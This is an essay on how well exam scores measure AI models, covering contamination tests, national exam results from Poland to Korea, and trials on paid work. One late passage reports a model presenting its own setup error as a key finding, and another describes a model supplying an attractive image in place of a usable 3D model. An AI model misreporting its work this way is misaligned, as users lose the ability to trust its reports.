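Memorising 30% of the answers would raise a model's score from 50% to 65%, but from 98% to only 98.6%. The stronger model gains almost nothing because it could have answered most of the memorised questions anyway. A small gap between old and new papers therefore means that the old score was not much inflated, but it doesn't prove that the developer kept the old papers out of the training data.

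The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data. For the examinations it gave GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, took three random strings of 50 characters from each question, and looked for any of them in the training text. This catches copies but can miss reworded or translated questions. Outsiders usually can't run this check because they don't have the data.

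Researchers can check for memorization by comparing a model's results on problems published before and after its training data ends. Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 programming problems published at different times in 2021 on Codeforces, a competition website. It regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. The model's training data mostly ended that month, and it is hard to explain such a sudden drop except by memorization.

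A comparison of dates is less convincing when the new questions may be harder than the old ones. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI dealt with this by having people write a close match for GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The new set, GSM1k, had about 1,200 problems, and Scale AI kept it private. To check the match, the researchers showed people five problems, only one of them new, and asked which was the odd one out. People chose correctly about 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

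Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Chance could produce a difference of 2 or 3 points between tests of this size, so the largest gaps were real. Models that assigned higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The strongest models showed little or no gap. This is reassuring about their scores but, for the reason given above, is weak evidence of what was in their training data.

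Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Google's small Gemma 2 9B got 87% of the originals right but averaged about 79% on the new versions, while GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. Gemma's scores had a spread of about 3 points across the 50 sets, so the 8-point drop is larger than chance would usually produce. Memorization may not be the only cause, since larger numbers would also make the arithmetic harder.

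The Apple researchers also added remarks that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks lowered GPT-4o's score by about 32 points and o1-preview's by about 17. This is better evidence of misreading than of contamination, and some pupils would make the same mistake.

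Contamination was still a problem in 2025. Mislav Balunović and colleagues run MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. They found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, where many models scored much higher than their results on newer contests would predict.

Another test is to withhold something the candidate needs. *지문없이 문제만 보여줬는데도…AI, 수능 문제 다 맞혀냈다* (장, 2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 a Korean newspaper gave an AI four questions from the previous year's CSAT language paper without the literary text they were about. The AI answered all four correctly from the answer options. With five options per question, random guessing would get all four right about once in 625 tries. But the paper had been public for a year, so the AI may have remembered it. It may also have known the literary works or found clues in the options. Repeating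 the test on the new paper, which pupils sat two days later, would have ruled out memory of the exam.

### New papers in Poland, Hungary and China

National examinations are useful for comparing dates because the questions stay secret until the day and become public soon afterwards.

One early test used Minerva, a language model that Google had trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. In 2022 Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues gave it that year's basic maths paper from Poland's school-leaving exam, without a calculator or other tools. A version with 62 billion parameters scored 57%, and the largest version, with 540 billion, scored 65%. The pass mark is 30%. The researchers noted that 57% was also the national average, but that figure was for 2021, when pupils sat a different paper.

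When xAI introduced its first Grok models in November 2023, it included results from the Hungarian school-leaving exam in maths. Hungary had published the paper at the end of May, after xAI had collected its training data. xAI marked the answers by hand and gave GPT-4 68%, Grok-1 59%, Anthropic's Claude 2 55% and GPT-3.5 41%. It called Grok's result a C and GPT-4's a B. Hungary uses grades from 1 to 5, with a 3 starting at 40% and a 4 at 60%, so the C and B presumably stand for a 3 and a 4. Grok missed the higher grade by one percentage point. Since xAI was marking its own model against its rivals, an outside examiner would have been better placed to judge such a close result.

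Keiran Paster, a machine learning researcher, then marked the same exam for a range of open models and compared the results with their GSM8K scores. Some small models that rivalled much larger ones on GSM8K fell well behind them on the exam. These models may have trained on the GSM8K test questions, but extensive training on one narrow kind of word problem would produce the same gap. The DeepMind model similarly did well on familiar types of question and poorly on others.

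In *GRIN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft describe their model, which scored 90.4% on GSM8K after training on a massive amount of synthetic data, or computer-generated text. They acknowledged that this left doubts about how it would do on real tasks, so they tested it on maths questions from the 2024 gaokao. The model's training ended on 3 June, and the exam began in China on 7 June.

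The model earned 46 of 73 marks. Llama 3 70B, a larger model from Meta, earned 35, Claude 3 Opus earned 51 and Google's Gemini Ultra 1.0 earned 52. The researchers used an English translation and marked the answers themselves. They included only the 14 questions that ask for a choice or a short answer. The other 77 of the exam's 150 marks are for five long problems with full working, so the model's 46 marks were 63% of the part it attempted but 31% of the whole exam.

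The model's working was also weaker than its marks suggest. Liu and colleagues found that some solutions reached right or partly right answers despite skipped steps or errors, and that the output for hard questions could change dramatically. This limits even the claim that the model could do these 14 questions. The result is still good evidence that the model had not memorised the answers, because the questions were not public when training ended.

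A fuller trial that summer produced weaker results. The Shanghai AI Laboratory gave seven models the Chinese, maths and English papers without the English listening test, which left 420 marks. Experienced examiners marked the written answers without knowing that machines had produced them. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came first with 303. All seven models failed maths, where the pass mark was 90 out of 150 and the best score was 75.

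By 2025 the totals were much higher. ByteDance's model scored 683 out of 750 (91%) with humanities subjects, compared with 72% for Qwen2-72B a year earlier. The two figures give only a rough idea of the improvement, because the subjects and markers were different and ByteDance's total included the marks the company had assumed for listening.

### Japan and Korea in 2026

Japanese universities share a national entrance test, held in January. Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* reports that the Tokyo company LifePrompt gave the 2026 test to the latest version of ChatGPT, which scored 97% over 15 subjects. It got full marks in nine, including maths and chemistry, and did worst in Japanese, with 90%. According to IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* (2026), pupils had sat the test only the weekend before. Candidates fill in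 machine-readable answer sheets, so there is little room for lenient marking.

The University of Tokyo also sets its own papers, with written answers. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* describes a study of these papers by LifePrompt and Kawaijuku, a company that prepares pupils for entrance exams. On the most competitive science track, which leads to medicine, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550, and the best human candidate scored 453 (Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026)). The model got full marks in maths. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview also beat the best human candidate.

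Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams* reports that the AI had failed all of the university's entrance exams in 2024. Different people marked the humans' and the models' answers, so the 50-mark lead depends on how strict each group was. But the rise from failing to first place in two years is too large for differences in marking to explain.

Korean pupils sat the CSAT on 19 November 2026. Koo Yu-gyeom, a computer science student at Soonchunhyang University, gave it to a large number of models as soon as the questions and official answers were public. 이 (2026), in *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은*, gives these totals:

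| Model | Total out of 450 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 450 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI), Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 449.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 449.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 438 |
| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | 434.5 |
| V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 432.7 |
| K-EXAONE 2.5 (LG AI Research) | 414.7 |
| Solar Pro 4 (Upstage) | 392.8 |
| Raon-1 Mini Preview (Krafton) | 357.2 |
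| Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro (KT) | 352.8 |

The models had no web search, calculator or other outside tools. They received the questions as text, with figures and graphs as images. Unlike pupils, they answered every elective, and Koo averaged the results. This averaging is harsher than the real rules for any model with a weak subject, because a pupil would avoid that subject. LG's model, for example, got 100 in maths, 98 in Korean and 96 in English, but only 70.7 out of 100 for science and social studies, where Koo doubled the average over 17 subjects. The test is unofficial, and the models differed in their settings and in whether they accepted images.

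Jung used the same exam, without English listening, and found much larger differences between consumer products. The free version of ChatGPT got two maths answers wrong and marked another 12 as unconfirmed, while OpenAI's best model got full marks in Koo's test. Whether "ChatGPT" aced the exam therefore depends on the version. Claude used the programming language Python to check two probability questions, an aid that candidates don't have.

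These results largely settle the question of contamination in this series of exams for the strongest models. A model that gets full marks on a day-old paper without search can't do better on an old one, so old papers can't be inflating its score. According to 박 (2026), in *AI가 만점 받는 시험평가 방식 전면개편해야*, a laboratory at Chungnam National University found that the AI of a year ago could already get full marks on the previous year's maths paper.

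How sure can anyone be about next year's paper? Claude answered all 74 of Jung's questions correctly. When a candidate makes no mistakes in n independent questions, the true rate of mistakes could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 74 questions that is 4%. A model with that rate would have a chance of

0.96³⁰ ≈ 0.29

of getting full marks on next year's maths paper, on which each candidate answers 30 questions. It would almost certainly do very well, but another perfect score is a much stronger prediction than one perfect score can support.

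### Why a new paper can still be familiar

Exam boards write new questions every year, but they keep the same syllabus and don't want to surprise pupils with the way they ask them. Edexcel set the inequalities 3y − 2 > 5 and 3p − 7 > 11 in papers only four months apart. A search for copied text would not match them, but someone who has practised one can solve the other.

Harder questions recur as well. In question 13 of the 2024 gaokao paper that Liu and colleagues used, the line tangent to y = eˣ + x at (0, 1) is also tangent to y = ln(x + 1) + a, and candidates must find a. The line is y = 2x + 1. The second curve has a slope of 2 where 1/(x + 1) = 2, so at x = −1/2. There the line has a height of 0 and the curve a height of a − ln 2, so a = ln 2. A 2016 gaokao paper had included a question about a line tangent to two logarithmic curves, which candidates could solve by the same method.

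The Microsoft model still got the 2024 question wrong because it assumed that (0, 1) lay on the second curve, which would make a equal to 1. It found the right answer after a hint about the curve and the point. So a model can get even a common type of question wrong, and a recent question isn't necessarily original.

Sometimes the resemblance is closer. One question in the 2025 AIME asked for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b these are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and since

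9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56

b + 7 must divide 56, which gives b = 21 or 49 and a sum of 70. Soon after the contest, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos pointed out that nearly the same problem was already on the question-and-answer site Quora. A model could have learnt the solution from there, although nobody had leaked the paper.

Whether this familiarity matters depends on the claim. Pupils practise on past papers with their teachers' encouragement, and a model that has learnt the usual question types from 20 years of papers is also well prepared for next year's, which will repeat most of those types. Familiarity therefore makes the prediction about next year's paper safer, but it makes the result weaker evidence of what the model can do on tasks that lack 20 years of similar questions.

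A change of syllabus offers a way to test how much a model's results depend on the habits of one exam board. A researcher could give the model the last paper of the old syllabus and the first paper of the new one, both dated after its training, and see how far its results fell compared with pupils', since schools need time to get used to a new syllabus. If the model's results hardly fell, its knowledge would depend less on those habits.

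### From examinations to work

Some researchers have tested models on work that people do for pay. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that follows progress in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The group's staff judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues.

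The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. On the linear GCSE papers of March 2013, 65% of the marks earned a B, but at Epoch it was a failure. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a manager would have rejected each piece of the models' work or sent it back, and someone would have had to find and fix the mistakes. In an exam, a candidate can make up for a bad answer with a good one elsewhere, but good graphs don't make a research report useful if its conclusion is false.

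GPT-6 Astra drew one such conclusion while running a small experiment on other models. It set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic from examples of Epoch's style, it included too much information, while a human designer drew a simple chart. Neither mistake comes from a gap in school mathematics. The models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones, and an examination consists almost entirely of clearly defined tasks.

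In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with six newer models, including the two in the title. None met the employee standard, although Astra had scored 450 out of 450 and Fable 449.3 when Koo tested them on the Korean exam that same month.

This comparison is weak in one obvious way, because a Korean school-leaver with full marks couldn't do an Epoch researcher's job either. The job needs much more than school knowledge, so the models' failures don't prove that they lack what the exam tests. But a school-leaver's result is useful to employers because they know how people with such results usually turn out after a few years of training. Nobody has comparable experience with models. Epoch's tasks are also few and come from a single employer.

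The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, using real freelance projects in architecture, animation, data analysis and other fields. People judge whether the model's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model at the index's launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and that less than a year later Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%. The researchers gave the newer models generous conditions, with up to 24 hours per project, professional software, and a second AI that criticised the work until it passed review or the budget ran out.

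They also found that models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. Models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art work that would take a person hours. Knowing how hard a job is for people therefore doesn't make it easy to predict whether a model can do it, even if the model has excellent exam results.

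Marking is harder here than in an exam. For one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was bare and misshapen. The researchers built an automated judge and adjusted it until its results for older models agreed with people's. Among newer models, it accepted 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's projects, while people accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it is useful for comparing models but not for deciding whether a client would pay.

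Researchers could test more directly whether exam knowledge carries over by measuring how well many models' exam marks predict their success at work that depends mainly on school mathematics, such as checking invoices or estimating materials for a builder. The exam would have to be hard enough to produce a wide range of marks, because six models with totals between 449.3 and 450 differ too little for their marks to predict much.

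Without such studies, the dependable way to find out is to give a model the work itself. Epoch has done this for basic charts. Hong and colleagues removed that task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.
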